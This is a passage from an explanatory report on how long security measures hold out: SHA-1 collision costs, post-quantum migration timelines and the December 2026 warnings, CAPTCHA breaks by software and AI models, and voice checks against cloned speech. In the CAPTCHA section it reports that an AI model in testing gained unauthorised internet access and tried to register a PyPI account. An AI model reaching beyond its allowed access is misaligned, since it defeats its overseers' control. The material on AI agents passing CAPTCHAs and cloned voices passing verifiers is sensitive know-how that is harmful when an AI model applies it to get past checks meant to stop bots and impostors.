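|---|---|---|
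| October 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000, researchers' estimate |
| February 2017 | About $275,000, interpolated | $110,000 to $560,000 for the costlier phase of the first collision |
| January 2020 | About $69,000, interpolated | $11,000, estimate for a plain collision |

The 2015 figure came from Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin, who had just produced a partial collision in ten days on 64 graphics processors. The low end of their estimate for a full collision was $75,000, but The Register's *Crypto cadre cloud-cracks SHA-1 with just $75k of compute cost* reported that amount as money they had spent. The partial collision would have cost about $2,000 on rented machines.

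Hardware accounted for nearly all of the gap in 2015. The three researchers had no faster attack than the one Walker assumed, but they had measured how well graphics processors run it, while Walker had counted only ordinary servers. Walker had warned in 2012 that leaving out graphics processors and custom chips probably made the estimate too reassuring.

Walker underestimated the number of operations a collision would take and overestimated the price of each one, and the two errors mostly cancelled. The first real SHA-1 collision, in 2017, took about 2^63.1 operations, almost nine times as many as Walker had assumed. At the hardware prices Walker projected for that year, it would have cost about $2.4 million. The more expensive of its two phases would actually have cost $560,000 at Amazon's list price, or $110,000 at its discounted price for spare capacity, so Walker's price per operation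 was roughly four to twenty times too high.

After 2017, the cost of a SHA-1 collision fell mainly because of better mathematics. Leurent and Peyrin reported in 2020 that they had cut the number of steps for a plain collision by a factor of about eleven. They estimated its cost at $11,000, a tenth of the lowest 2017 price, so cheaper hardware contributed little. They spent $75,000 carrying out the harder chosen-prefix collision, which put breaking SHA-1 within reach of a university research project a year before Walker's date.

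Some of Schneier's readers spotted problems with the forecast within hours. One calculated that a SHA-1 operation took about 2^8 cycles rather than 2^14, which would make the attack 64 times cheaper. Another pointed out that the server Amazon rented for four cents was about ten times weaker than the one in the calculation. With both corrections, the forecast becomes about $430,000 for 2012 and $108,000 for 2015. The 2015 figure is inside the range that Stevens and colleagues published three years later, though this is partly luck, since neither reader was pricing graphics processors. Walker replied that he welcomed any better model, but he dismissed arguments about migration that came without a model or data.

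Despite these mistakes, Walker's dates were off by only a year or so. When the price of an attack halves every 18 months, a tenfold error in cost moves the date by five years, so a forecaster who has roughly the right attack can still be useful with careless price estimates. Rivest's estimate was wrong by a factor of two trillion, even by the standards of 1978, and an error that large moves the date by about 60 years.

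### How long the data must stay secret

Forecasts of a break also depend on what the cryptography protects. A forged signature is no use to an attacker after the certificate has expired, but someone who records an encrypted message today can decrypt it once a method exists.

This matters most for quantum computers. In 1994, the year RSA-129 was factored, Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, which would break RSA. The same approach would also break elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main family of public-key systems. Nobody had a machine remotely capable of either attack, and organisations had to decide when to start replacing systems that still worked.

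Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the decision to an inequality with three quantities:

- x is the number of years the data must stay secret.
- y is the number of years it will take to migrate to new cryptography.
- z is the number of years until someone can break the old cryptography.

If x + y is greater than z, some data will be exposed.

Suppose a clinic's records must stay confidential for ten years, its migration starts in 2026 and takes six years, and a code-breaking quantum computer arrives in 2038. Then x + y is 16 and z is 12. The clinic finishes migrating in 2032, six years before the machine exists, but the records it sends between 2028 and 2032 are still exposed. A record sent in 2031, for example, has to stay secret until 2041, and an eavesdropper who stored it can read it from 2038. To avoid this, the clinic would have had to start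 migrating in 2022.

The weak point of the inequality is z, which nobody knows. In 2015 Mosca put the chance that someone would break 2,048-bit RSA with a quantum computer at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. Vought wrote in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a White House memorandum dated 24 June 2026, that no such machine was yet known to exist. The break has apparently not happened, but this hardly tests the forecast, which gave a six-in-seven chance of no break by 2026. The 2031 figure will be a better test.

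Since 2019 Mosca and Marco Piani have also surveyed specialists for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, asking how likely it is that a quantum computer could break 2,048-bit RSA within 24 hours by various dates. In 2024 the 32 respondents' average estimate for the next ten years was about 19% using the low ends of the ranges they chose and 34% using the high ends. Most therefore expected no break within ten years, but a chance of about one in four is still far too high for anyone whose data must stay secure for 20 years.

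### 2030 and 2035

Governments planned in much the same way. In 2022, National Security Memorandum 10 set a US goal of moving off quantum-vulnerable cryptography by 2035, according to Stern's (2026) conference slides on the history of US post-quantum policy. That allowed 13 years for the move.

President Trump's executive order of 22 June 2026 brought part of it forward. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee, attributes this to the possibility that foreign actors are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. In the memorandum that turns the order into instructions for agencies, Vought writes that a code-breaking quantum computer may arrive "in the coming decade". He cites no probability, but the surveys' range is compatible with that timing.

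The memorandum requires agencies to move their most important and sensitive systems to post-quantum methods for agreeing on secret keys by the end of 2030. This step protects data from being recorded now and read later. Digital signatures on those systems must follow in 2031, and everything else by 2035. Agencies must give priority to systems holding data that will still be sensitive in 2030, a criterion that corresponds to Mosca's x. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the order had moved the whole deadline from 2035 to 2030, but only the first stage moved that far.

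These dates leave less time than they seem to. If a quantum computer arrives in 2036, an agency that finishes migrating in December 2030 has protected its older traffic only if that traffic stops needing secrecy within about five years. For a low-priority system that migrates in late 2035, the limit is about one year.

NIST aligned its standards with this timetable in October 2026, in the final version of Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026). Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030, meaning that agencies may still use them but accept the risk. NIST will ban them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), published on 27 October. Five weeks later, NIST was preparing to replace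 the timetable.

### The warning of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, but neither the companies nor the US agencies have publicly named an affected algorithm or described a method. Readers therefore can't work out from the public record how many steps an attack would take or what it would cost, the two numbers every forecast above depends on.

On 2 December, the National Security Agency told the owners, operators and vendors of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said the discoveries were not an immediate and widespread threat. But they also said the discoveries added to existing concerns about quantum computing and, as Otto reports, called the two together "a significant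 threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

Mosca's inequality partly reconciles the notices. A threat that is years from practical use can still be a reason to migrate now if the data must stay secret for decades and the equipment takes years to replace. Military networks have both problems. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted information, and that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection now could mean costly replacement later. An earlier rule requires new purchases for national security systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

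Other authorities took positions between these two. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). Specialists interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, was surprised that the NSA had issued such a warning and called it "quite rare"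 in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto).

Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call the same day. NIST (2026) followed on 3 December, asking organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transitions, starting with high-risk systems. It said its own projections urgently needed re-examining. It also promised a faster timetable for withdrawing the older standards, as Soghoian (2026) noted in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

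Some early coverage confused the warning with research on lattices that Anthropic had published earlier that week. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered its long-term confidence in the structured lattices those standards use. NIST assessed the published work and remained confident in its standards. The labs said in their joint statement of 5 December that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

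The labs' new target for migrating their own systems may be the most informative part of their statement. They now aim to migrate in the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving sooner. The previous target was several years away, and the new one leaves about seven months at most. The two companies know what their models found, and they are moving much faster than the federal timetable requires. But they also have other reasons to move quickly, so the target is not a reliable sign of when cryptography will fail. A technology company can change its own software much faster than a government department can replace its equipment, and companies that have publicly urged everyone else to hurry would look odd if they took until 2030.

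They also gave a reason for haste unrelated to quantum computers. They point out that research labs exist outside the United States too, so another group with a capable model could find the same weaknesses. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. How long these measures help depends on how soon other developers' models can do the same mathematics. Mosca and Piani asked specialists about quantum hardware, so their surveys don't estimate this.

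## How long have CAPTCHAs held out against software?

A CAPTCHA's security depends on the assumption that software can't yet do something most people find easy. That assumption is much vaguer than a count of computing steps.

In 2003 Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford tried to make the idea of a CAPTCHA more rigorous in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*. They argued that a good CAPTCHA is useful whether or not software can pass it. Either websites have a reliable way to tell people from software, or someone has written a program that solves a problem AI researchers considered hard.

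Von Ahn and colleagues borrowed a method from cryptography. They wanted each CAPTCHA to come with a proof, like the one for SPHINCS, that breaking it would mean solving a problem experts believe is hard. They called an AI problem hard if no existing program solved it at a given success rate within a given time and AI researchers agreed that writing one would be difficult. A test qualified as a CAPTCHA if most people could pass it and any program that passed it more often than a stated rate could be used to solve the hard problem.

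Few deployed CAPTCHAs come with a proof that software can break them only by solving a named AI problem, so a forecaster can't simply predict when AI will solve that problem. Some puzzles can even be solved without the skill they seem to test. Two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences took picture-rotating puzzles from real websites and wrote a conventional script, using techniques older than modern AI, that solved all ten in their test at 0.006 seconds each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and got seven right, as Pogorelec reported in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (2026). Breaking that puzzle therefore required no advance in AI. An attacker can also pay a person to solve a puzzle, which defeats the check without any progress in AI.

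Using CAPTCHAs may also have shortened the time they held out against software. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), a paper on new kinds of CAPTCHA, argues that once people can label examples of a task at scale, developers will inevitably be able to train a model to do it. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer note that CAPTCHA operators have often used visitors' answers as such labels.

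### Distorted text

Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* dates the first CAPTCHAs to the late 1990s, when text-reading software had trouble with warped words. The first academic break came in 2003, when a program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, read 92% of the images from EZ-Gimpy, a one-word CAPTCHA that Yahoo used. Its success rate was 33% on Gimpy, a harder version with several overlapping words.

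Criminals had software that could pass CAPTCHAs by 2008. That February the security company Websense reported that spammers were using programs to open free email accounts, and that the programs succeeded about one time in three at Microsoft and one in five at Google. In the autumn Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad of Newcastle University published an attack on Microsoft's CAPTCHA that needed little computing power, and estimated that it would succeed more than 60% of the time. In 2011 Elie Bursztein, Matthieu Martin and John Mitchell tested software on text CAPTCHAs from 15 well-known websites and beat 13 of them, counting a CAPTCHA as beaten if the software passed at least one time in a hundred.

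Google bought the CAPTCHA service reCAPTCHA in 2009. In 2014 it announced that its own software could read the service's hardest text with 99.8% accuracy. It kept the text version running until 31 March 2018.

That date applies only to websites that used Google's service. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues inspected 200 of the world's most popular websites for *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) and found that 14 still used distorted text, about two decades after Mori and Malik's result.

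### Image grids

Google released its next version, reCAPTCHA v2, in 2014. Visitors tick a box, and if Google's software finds their behaviour suspicious, they must select the squares of a photo grid that contain, for example, traffic lights. Ng Chong, who runs information technology at United Nations University, told Live Science that Google was betting that recognising objects in messy photographs was "still a uniquely human skill".

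The image puzzles held out against software for less than two years. In 2016 a program by Suphannee Sivakorn and two colleagues solved 70.78% of them, taking about 19 seconds each. Searles and colleagues list a later program that solved 85%, and in 2024 Plesner and colleagues reported solving 100%.

The 100% means that every run eventually got past reCAPTCHA. Live Science wrongly describes the software as solving the puzzles correctly every time. It often chose wrong pictures, and its image classifier picked the right object in about 82% of test images, but reCAPTCHA can show another puzzle when a visitor fails one. In the final comparison, the software went through 2.7 puzzles on average before Google accepted it. One person working under the same conditions needed 3.5, a difference that may be due to chance. The 70% from 2016 is a success rate for puzzles, so part of the rise to 100% comes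 from a change in what the researchers counted.

Ten years later, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (*Robot Visions*, 2026) ran free software on an ordinary laptop against 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions and passed 92.6% of them. The software solved only 58% of single puzzles of one type and 43.5% of the other. The session pass rate can be higher because a session can include several puzzles. With three independent tries at 58%, the chance of at least one success is about 93%.

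The success rate has therefore improved less since 2016 than the headline figures suggest, and what an attacker needs has changed more. Sivakorn and Gottlieb paid nothing per attempt and found that someone with no technical skill could also beat reCAPTCHA.

### Background scoring

Besides showing picture puzzles, Google's reCAPTCHA uses background evidence to estimate whether a visitor is a person, and that estimate determines how many puzzles the visitor sees. Plesner and colleagues' software needed up to 58 puzzles to get through in one set-up and never more than eight in another.

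Other services work similarly. According to Live Science, the evidence includes the device, the past traffic from its internet address, the browser's stored history and how the visitor moves around a page. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, shows no puzzle. It gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, and the website decides what to do about low scores.

Scoring is now the most common form of CAPTCHA. For *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) crawled the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found one of four major CAPTCHA services on 35,786 of them. Two-thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors, and a quarter used v2.

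Researchers reported beating reCAPTCHA v3 in 2019, within months of its release, with a 97.4% success rate in a simplified setting. A later team reached 99.6% after months of preparation. Commercial solving services have been less successful against v3. Ousat and colleagues bought 100 answers from each of seven services for every type of CAPTCHA the service covered. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 every time, but against v3 they averaged 23%, with three services at zero and the best at 63%.

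Ousat and colleagues also tested AI agents, programs that operate a web browser on a user's instructions. Some combinations of agent and browser exceeded the 23%, passing v3 in at least 18 of 20 attempts, while others never passed.

| Generation | First academic break | Practical exploit | Exploit lag (years) | Documented abuse | Retirement, and whom it binds | Retirement lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
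| Distorted text | 2003 | Autumn 2008 | 5 | February 2008 | March 2018, users of reCAPTCHA v1 | 9 |
| Google's image grid | 2016 | 2016 | Less than 1 | No clear first date | Not yet | More than 10, censored |
| reCAPTCHA v3 scoring | 2019 | July 2026 at the latest | 7 at most | No clear first date | Not yet | Censored |

These dates depend more on how a break is defined than the cryptographic ones do. Requiring a 90% success rate instead of 70% would move the break of the image grid from 2016 to 2024. Even so, the grid has stayed in service longer after its practical exploit than DES, MD5, SHA-1 or WEP did, by the dates used for them. Google has since merged v2 and v3 into the broader Google Cloud Fraud Defense, but the checks work as before, so the merger does not count as a retirement.

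### People against published solvers

A CAPTCHA must also be easy for people, and it often isn't. Searles and colleagues paid 1,400 people to solve ten CAPTCHAs each, all of types used on real websites, and compared their results with the best published results for software.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Software: seconds | Software: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA tick-box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
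| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Less than 1 | 99.8% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | Not available | 5.3 | 96% |

Software was more accurate than people wherever the researchers could compare them. It was also faster, except on reCAPTCHA images, where the times overlap. The comparison is slightly unfair to people on distorted text, because the researchers counted an answer as accurate when participants agreed on it, and most disagreements were about capital letters. Ignoring capitalization raises agreement to between 73% and 93%.

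The comparison between software and people is also somewhat unfair to CAPTCHAs, because the software results come from separate papers, some of them several years older than the tests on people, and each paper describes a program built for one type of puzzle. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* points out that vendors can switch cheaply to a new type, which forces attackers to rebuild a specialised solver. Replacing DES took decades because the cipher was built into equipment, but a CAPTCHA vendor can update the puzzle on every client's website at once. For years this let defenders recover from each break.

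### One solver for every puzzle

General-purpose AI models threaten that recovery, since a model that can follow instructions about any picture needs no new training when the puzzle changes. Teoh and colleagues published the first such solver in 2025. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types. They then ran it for 30 days on puzzles it had never seen, which live websites had set and attackers had sent to paid human solvers, and it solved 70.6% of them.

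The method was expensive, however. Sivakorn and Gottlieb put its cost at 2.4 cents a puzzle, or about $40 per thousand correct answers at a 60.7% success rate. The services that Ousat and colleagues tested charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand.

The models scored much lower on other benchmarks of the time. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 types, which people solved 93.3% of the time. The best AI agent, running OpenAI's o3 model, scored 40.0%, and the other eight models scored between 5% and 25%. The researchers left out distorted text and simple picture-sorting because basic software could already solve them, so the benchmark covers the puzzles most likely to resist software. Each agent apparently tried one puzzle of each type, so 40% would be eight puzzles out of 20.

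A benchmark that gives 20 types of CAPTCHA equal weight is a poor guide to a typical website, because reCAPTCHA had a 97.3% share in a survey of 15.2 million websites with CAPTCHAs, cited by Searles and colleagues. To try to correct for this, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorCAPTCHA*, identified the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 real websites, sorted them into 18 kinds and weighted each by how often a simulated visitor would meet it. A small model that they had trained on artificial CAPTCHAs achieved a weighted pass rate 9.4% higher than that of the runner-up, Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers can train such models too, so the scores of general models understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

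By mid-2026 the best general models could solve many CAPTCHAs. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle in a simulated browser. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 70%. Four of the eight models read every distorted text correctly. Opus 4.6's score fell to 62% on harder versions of five of the types. The 90% can't be compared directly with the 40% from *Open CaptchaWorld* a year earlier, because the puzzles were different.

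Song and colleagues then required that the clicks and drags leading to a correct answer also look like a genuine attempt to solve the puzzle. On the eight puzzle types that allowed this check, the success rate fell from 88% to 24% for Opus 4.6, from 66% to 26% for GPT-5.4 and from 71% to 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) similarly reports that agents and people did equally well on two kinds of image CAPTCHA but could be reliably told apart by their clicking patterns.

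These results help explain why vendors have moved to background scoring, but they don't show how long scoring will keep working. The agents in both studies had no particular reason to click like a person, whereas the 97.4% and 99.6% results against reCAPTCHA v3 came from researchers who were trying to pass.

Researchers can still invent puzzles that defeat current models. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (February 2026), people solved 98.8% of a new set on the first try, while every AI agent tested did badly. But the paper has no data on how the puzzles hold up against later models or software trained on them.

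### The contradictory reports of September 2026

On 7 September 2026, *« I'm Not a Robot »* (Lausson, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of a game made of CAPTCHAs, according to an engineer at the company. Neal Agarwal, an independent developer, made the game as a parody. Its tasks include finding Wally in a wall of graffiti, drawing a perfect circle, parking a car and breaking up with a "girlfriend", according to *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

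Four days later, Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, described an incident from an Anthropic security report. During testing, the company's Mythos 5 model gained unauthorised access to the internet and tried to open an account on PyPI, a public index of Python software. The sign-up page had a CAPTCHA that required the model to find the shape that didn't match the others, and the model kept going over the same images until the puzzle expired. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, compared the two reports and wrote, "It's hard to know what to believe right now."

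Both reports can be true. Each describes a single episode, and a model that passes live CAPTCHAs 60% of the time will fail on its first attempt 40% of the time. The two models also had different tasks and conditions.

A model's success depends partly on the type of puzzle. In Song and colleagues' test, Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the puzzles that involve moving a slider but only 56% of those that involve clicking icons in the right order.

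Time limits matter too. According to Sivakorn and Gottlieb, a reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes without an answer, so a model that reasons at length can run out of time even if it has found the right answer. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* describes a test of three 2025 models on reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. GPT-5 did worst largely because it spent so long reconsidering its choices that the puzzles timed out. Players of Agarwal's game seem to have more freedom, since one of Schneier's readers worked out a level by trial and error.

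Models also have trouble clicking precisely. The Bern researchers tested models on a screen of coloured rings where the visitor must click the one with a gap. The models mostly failed, but their explanations were right. One correctly described its target as a cyan ring in the lower middle of the screen but gave a position too inaccurate to hit it. According to Schneier, Mythos 5 had a related problem when it struggled at one point to work out that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window.

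Some zeros in the test results are refusals. Comet, an AI browser from the company Perplexity, declined every login task that Ousat and colleagues gave it, citing concerns about getting around authentication. Its score reflects a safety policy and doesn't measure its ability. Refusal doesn't explain the PyPI case, because Mythos 5 kept trying.

For a forecast, one tool's success matters more than another's failure, because an attacker can choose the best tool for each puzzle, retry, and drop a model that gets stuck. GPT-4o failed on the rotating pictures nine times out of ten, but a short script solved them.

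### What a CAPTCHA costs an attacker

The people who publish these numbers often have something to sell. Roundtable, for example, is building its own system for proving that a visitor is human, so it gains if customers lose faith in CAPTCHAs. Its test was also small, with 75 runs across three models, or about 25 each, and Claude's lead over Gemini comes to a single run.

CAPTCHA vendors have the opposite interest. After the 2024 result, Google told *New Scientist* that most of reCAPTCHA's protection was by then invisible to visitors. Arkose Labs markets its game-like puzzles as a way to make attacks unprofitable. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* supports a version of this argument, because AI agents take many steps per puzzle and the attacker pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones.

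CAPTCHAs do raise costs, and the public prices of solving services show by how much. These services have sold answers since the 2000s, at first by paying large numbers of people very little to type them in. Marti Motoyama and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, found in 2010 that the price had fallen to about $1 per thousand. Sixteen years later, the seven services in Ousat and colleagues' study charge $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand, and some mix human workers with software. The size of the market is poorly known, and one estimate cited in the study ranges from $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year.

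Suppose a criminal has a million stolen passwords, of which 1,000 still work, and needs a CAPTCHA answer for every login attempt. At $2 per thousand answers, the criminal spends $2,000, or $2 for each account that opens. That is a small expense if some of the accounts have payment cards attached. A spammer who earns 50 cents from every thousand comments would lose $1.50 on them, so the same CAPTCHA is quite useful to a small blog even though it is worthless to a bank.

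Some criminals pay for CAPTCHA-solving services. Ousat and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 groups that try stolen passwords in bulk, which found that 65% of their attacks used both these services and internet connections that disguised where the traffic came from. About 85% of the targeted organisations had some form of bot detection.

Human labour had thus made the security assumption economically false long before software could reliably read the pictures. It also limits how much damage AI can do. If people will answer a thousand puzzles for a dollar or two, a program that does it for free saves the attacker only that much. AI could matter more where the services are still expensive or unreliable. Only two of the seven services offered answers for hCaptcha, a competitor of reCAPTCHA, and one of them succeeded 58% of the time on hCaptcha's harder setting.

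CAPTCHAs also take up honest visitors' time. At about 20 seconds each, a thousand customers together spend five and a half hours on image puzzles that an attacker can have solved for a few dollars. Searles and colleagues ran a separate study of people who give up, in which 174 of the 574 who started (30%) left before the end, even though they were being paid. People who thought they were creating an account were more than twice as likely to leave as those who knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs.

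Website owners keep CAPTCHAs anyway. Chong told Live Science that they are the status quo, easy to set up and fairly cheap. They also still stop crude software, whose operators won't bother to pay for answers. Websites that score visitors in the background also need another check for those they can't classify, because turning them all away would lock out real people with an unusual browser or no browsing history. Plesner and colleagues note that websites often fall back on reCAPTCHA v2. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call that fallback the weakest link, since software that fails the scoring gets a puzzle it can solve. Credentials that prove a person is behind a request could replace the puzzles, but few websites can rely on their visitors having one.

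### Customers that are software

CAPTCHAs also assume that a website wants human visitors and not software, which von Ahn and colleagues had no reason to doubt in 2003. AI agents now book, shop and fill in forms for real customers, so a shop that blocks them can lose sales.

Agents already run into CAPTCHAs regularly. WebVoyager, a benchmark of everyday web tasks, was meant to exclude websites that show them. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a revision of the benchmark, reports that this is getting difficult because widely used sites such as Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary now sometimes show CAPTCHAs to suspected bots or block them. The paper calls it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs on their own.

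An AI agent that gets stuck on a CAPTCHA can hand it to the customer it is working for. *AgentBay* (2025) describes a system in which a person can take over the agent's browser when this happens. The agent's model failed 36% of its attempts at CAPTCHAs, and a person could clear one in 15 to 20 seconds on average. The website then receives a correct answer from a human, as the CAPTCHA's designers intended, but software does everything else. A ticket tout could use the same system, and the CAPTCHA could not distinguish the tout from an ordinary customer.

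A website that wants to admit one AI agent and refuse another needs to know whom each works for, which no puzzle can establish. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) cites a draft internet standard, Web Bot Auth, under which an agent signs its requests cryptographically so that a website can recognise it. The paper itself proposes a reverse CAPTCHA, a timed test that AI agents can pass and people can't.

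## How long did voice checks survive synthetic speech?

Unlike a CAPTCHA, which only has to establish that a visitor is human, a voiceprint check has to establish which human is calling. It relies on impostors being unable to produce the account holder's voice. Researchers showed in 1999 that a computer could do this, 14 years before Barclays began replacing its security questions with voice recognition. Banks adopted voiceprints after a break had been published, whereas the ciphers, hash functions and CAPTCHAs described above were all in use before anyone published a break.

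### How the software scores a caller

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of voice authentication. Developers first train the system on many voices to learn which features distinguish one speaker from another. Each customer then records some speech, and the system stores a compact summary of it, called a voiceprint. On later calls, the system scores the caller's speech against the voiceprint and accepts the caller only if the score exceeds a threshold.

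Older systems get the score by comparing two statistical models, one of the customer's voice and one of other people's voices. For a speech sample X,

score(X) = log p(X | customer) − log p(X | other people)

A score of zero means that X fits both models equally well, and a high score means that it fits the customer's model much better. Newer systems turn each sample into a long list of numbers and measure how similar the new list is to the stored one.

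In both designs, the right threshold depends on who the impostors are. Pellom and Hansen's *An Experimental Study of Speaker Verification Sensitivity to Computer Voice-Altered Imposters*, one of the two 1999 experiments, includes the scores that show why. Genuine customers scored about 3 on average, while impostors speaking in their own voices most often scored about 0.4. With the threshold at 1.56, the system wrongly rejected 1.45% of customers and wrongly accepted 1.45% of impostors. Specialists compare systems by this equal error rate, the rate at which the two errors match.

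Speech software trained on a customer's recordings produces audio that matches the customer's voice, so it scores in the same range as real customers. Any threshold that rejects the synthetic speech will also reject customers.

### Two experiments in 1999

Pellom and Hansen tested a voice check using recordings of 138 people reading number sequences such as "twenty-six, fifty-one, eighty-seven". When they altered the impostors' speech by computer to resemble each customer's, the share of impostors the system accepted rose from 1.45% to 86.1%.

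With the threshold raised to 2.53, the system accepted only 0.04% of ordinary impostors, but it still accepted 34.6% of the altered voices and rejected a quarter of genuine customers.

Earlier work had suggested that imitation was a minor problem. Pellom and Hansen cite a 1975 study in which professional mimics raised the false acceptance rate only from 1% to 4%.

*On the security of HMM-based speaker verification systems against imposture* (Masuko, Hitotsumatsu and colleagues, 1999) reports a test of a system that asks the speaker for an unpredictable phrase, the usual defence against recordings. This defence doesn't help much against a synthesiser, which can speak whatever phrase the system asks for. The system accepted no human impostors but more than 70% of synthetic voices, even though the researchers had trained the speech software on one sentence from each customer.

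Both experiments took place in laboratories, and Pellom and Hansen had advantages that a fraudster would rarely have. They had 92 recorded phrases from each customer, of the same kind as the test phrases, and their system didn't check whether the caller had said the right numbers.

### Better against people, no better against copies

An international team returned to the question in 2010, first with a small set of speakers and then a larger one. *Evaluation of Speaker Verification Security and Detection of HMM-based Synthetic Speech*, published by De Leon, Pucher and colleagues in 2012, gave the full results for two verification systems tested on 283 people. The systems had equal error rates of 0.284% and 0.002% against human impostors, but they accepted 85.5% and 81.3% of synthetic copies of the speakers' voices.

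De Leon and colleagues also report that Masuko's team tried to repair its system by making it check the pitch of the voice. Acceptance of synthetic speech fell to 32%, but acceptance of human impostors rose from zero to 1.8%. The 1.8% rate is 180 times what NIST now allows for checks of other bodily traits.

In the most recent test, from January 2026, Hong, Jiang and colleagues copied the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available cloning systems, using 20 minutes of speech from each person (*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*). They set the verifier's false acceptance rate at 0.01%, as NIST requires. The verifier accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the copies, depending on the cloning system.

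| Experiment | Speakers | Human impostors accepted | Synthetic or altered voices accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masuko and colleagues, 1999 | 20 | 0% | Over 70% |
| Pellom and Hansen, 1999 | 138 | 1.45% | 86.1% |
| De Leon and colleagues, 2012, first system | 283 | 0.284% | 85.5% |
| De Leon and colleagues, 2012, second system | 283 | 0.002% | 81.3% |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 50 | 0.01% | 43.1–82.7% |

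The recordings and languages differ, so small differences between rows mean little. Even so, the middle column shows large gains after 1999, while the last column shows none comparable. Developers spent those years making the software better at telling people apart, which did little to help it detect copied voices.

The 2026 paper's abstract says that cloned voices can easily bypass "commercial speaker verification systems", but the verifier in the experiment is a research model that the team trained itself. The result is therefore evidence about a widely used design and doesn't give the failure rate of any product that a bank has bought.

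### Detecting the synthesis

If a copy sounds enough like the customer, the remaining option is to look for signs that a machine made it. De Leon and colleagues built a detector that examines a property of sound waves that human ears are fairly insensitive to. When they trained it on output from the synthesiser used in the attack, it classified every sample correctly, and adding it to the voice check cut the share of copies accepted from over 81% to zero.

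That arrangement requires the defender to know which synthesiser the attacker will use and to build a synthetic voice for every customer. A more practical version caught 90.1% of the fakes when trained on human speech passed through the synthesiser's sound-generating component, but 6.3% when trained with a different component.

Since 2015, speech researchers have run a series of contests called ASVspoof, in which teams test detectors on a shared collection of real and fake speech. The best entry in the first contest had an equal error rate of 0.41% on synthesis methods in its training data and 2.01% on methods it had not been trained on. The 2017 contest covered replayed recordings, and the best entry's rate was 6.73%. In 2019 the winner's rate on synthetic speech was 0.22%, although 11 of the 13 synthesis methods in the final test were new to the detectors.

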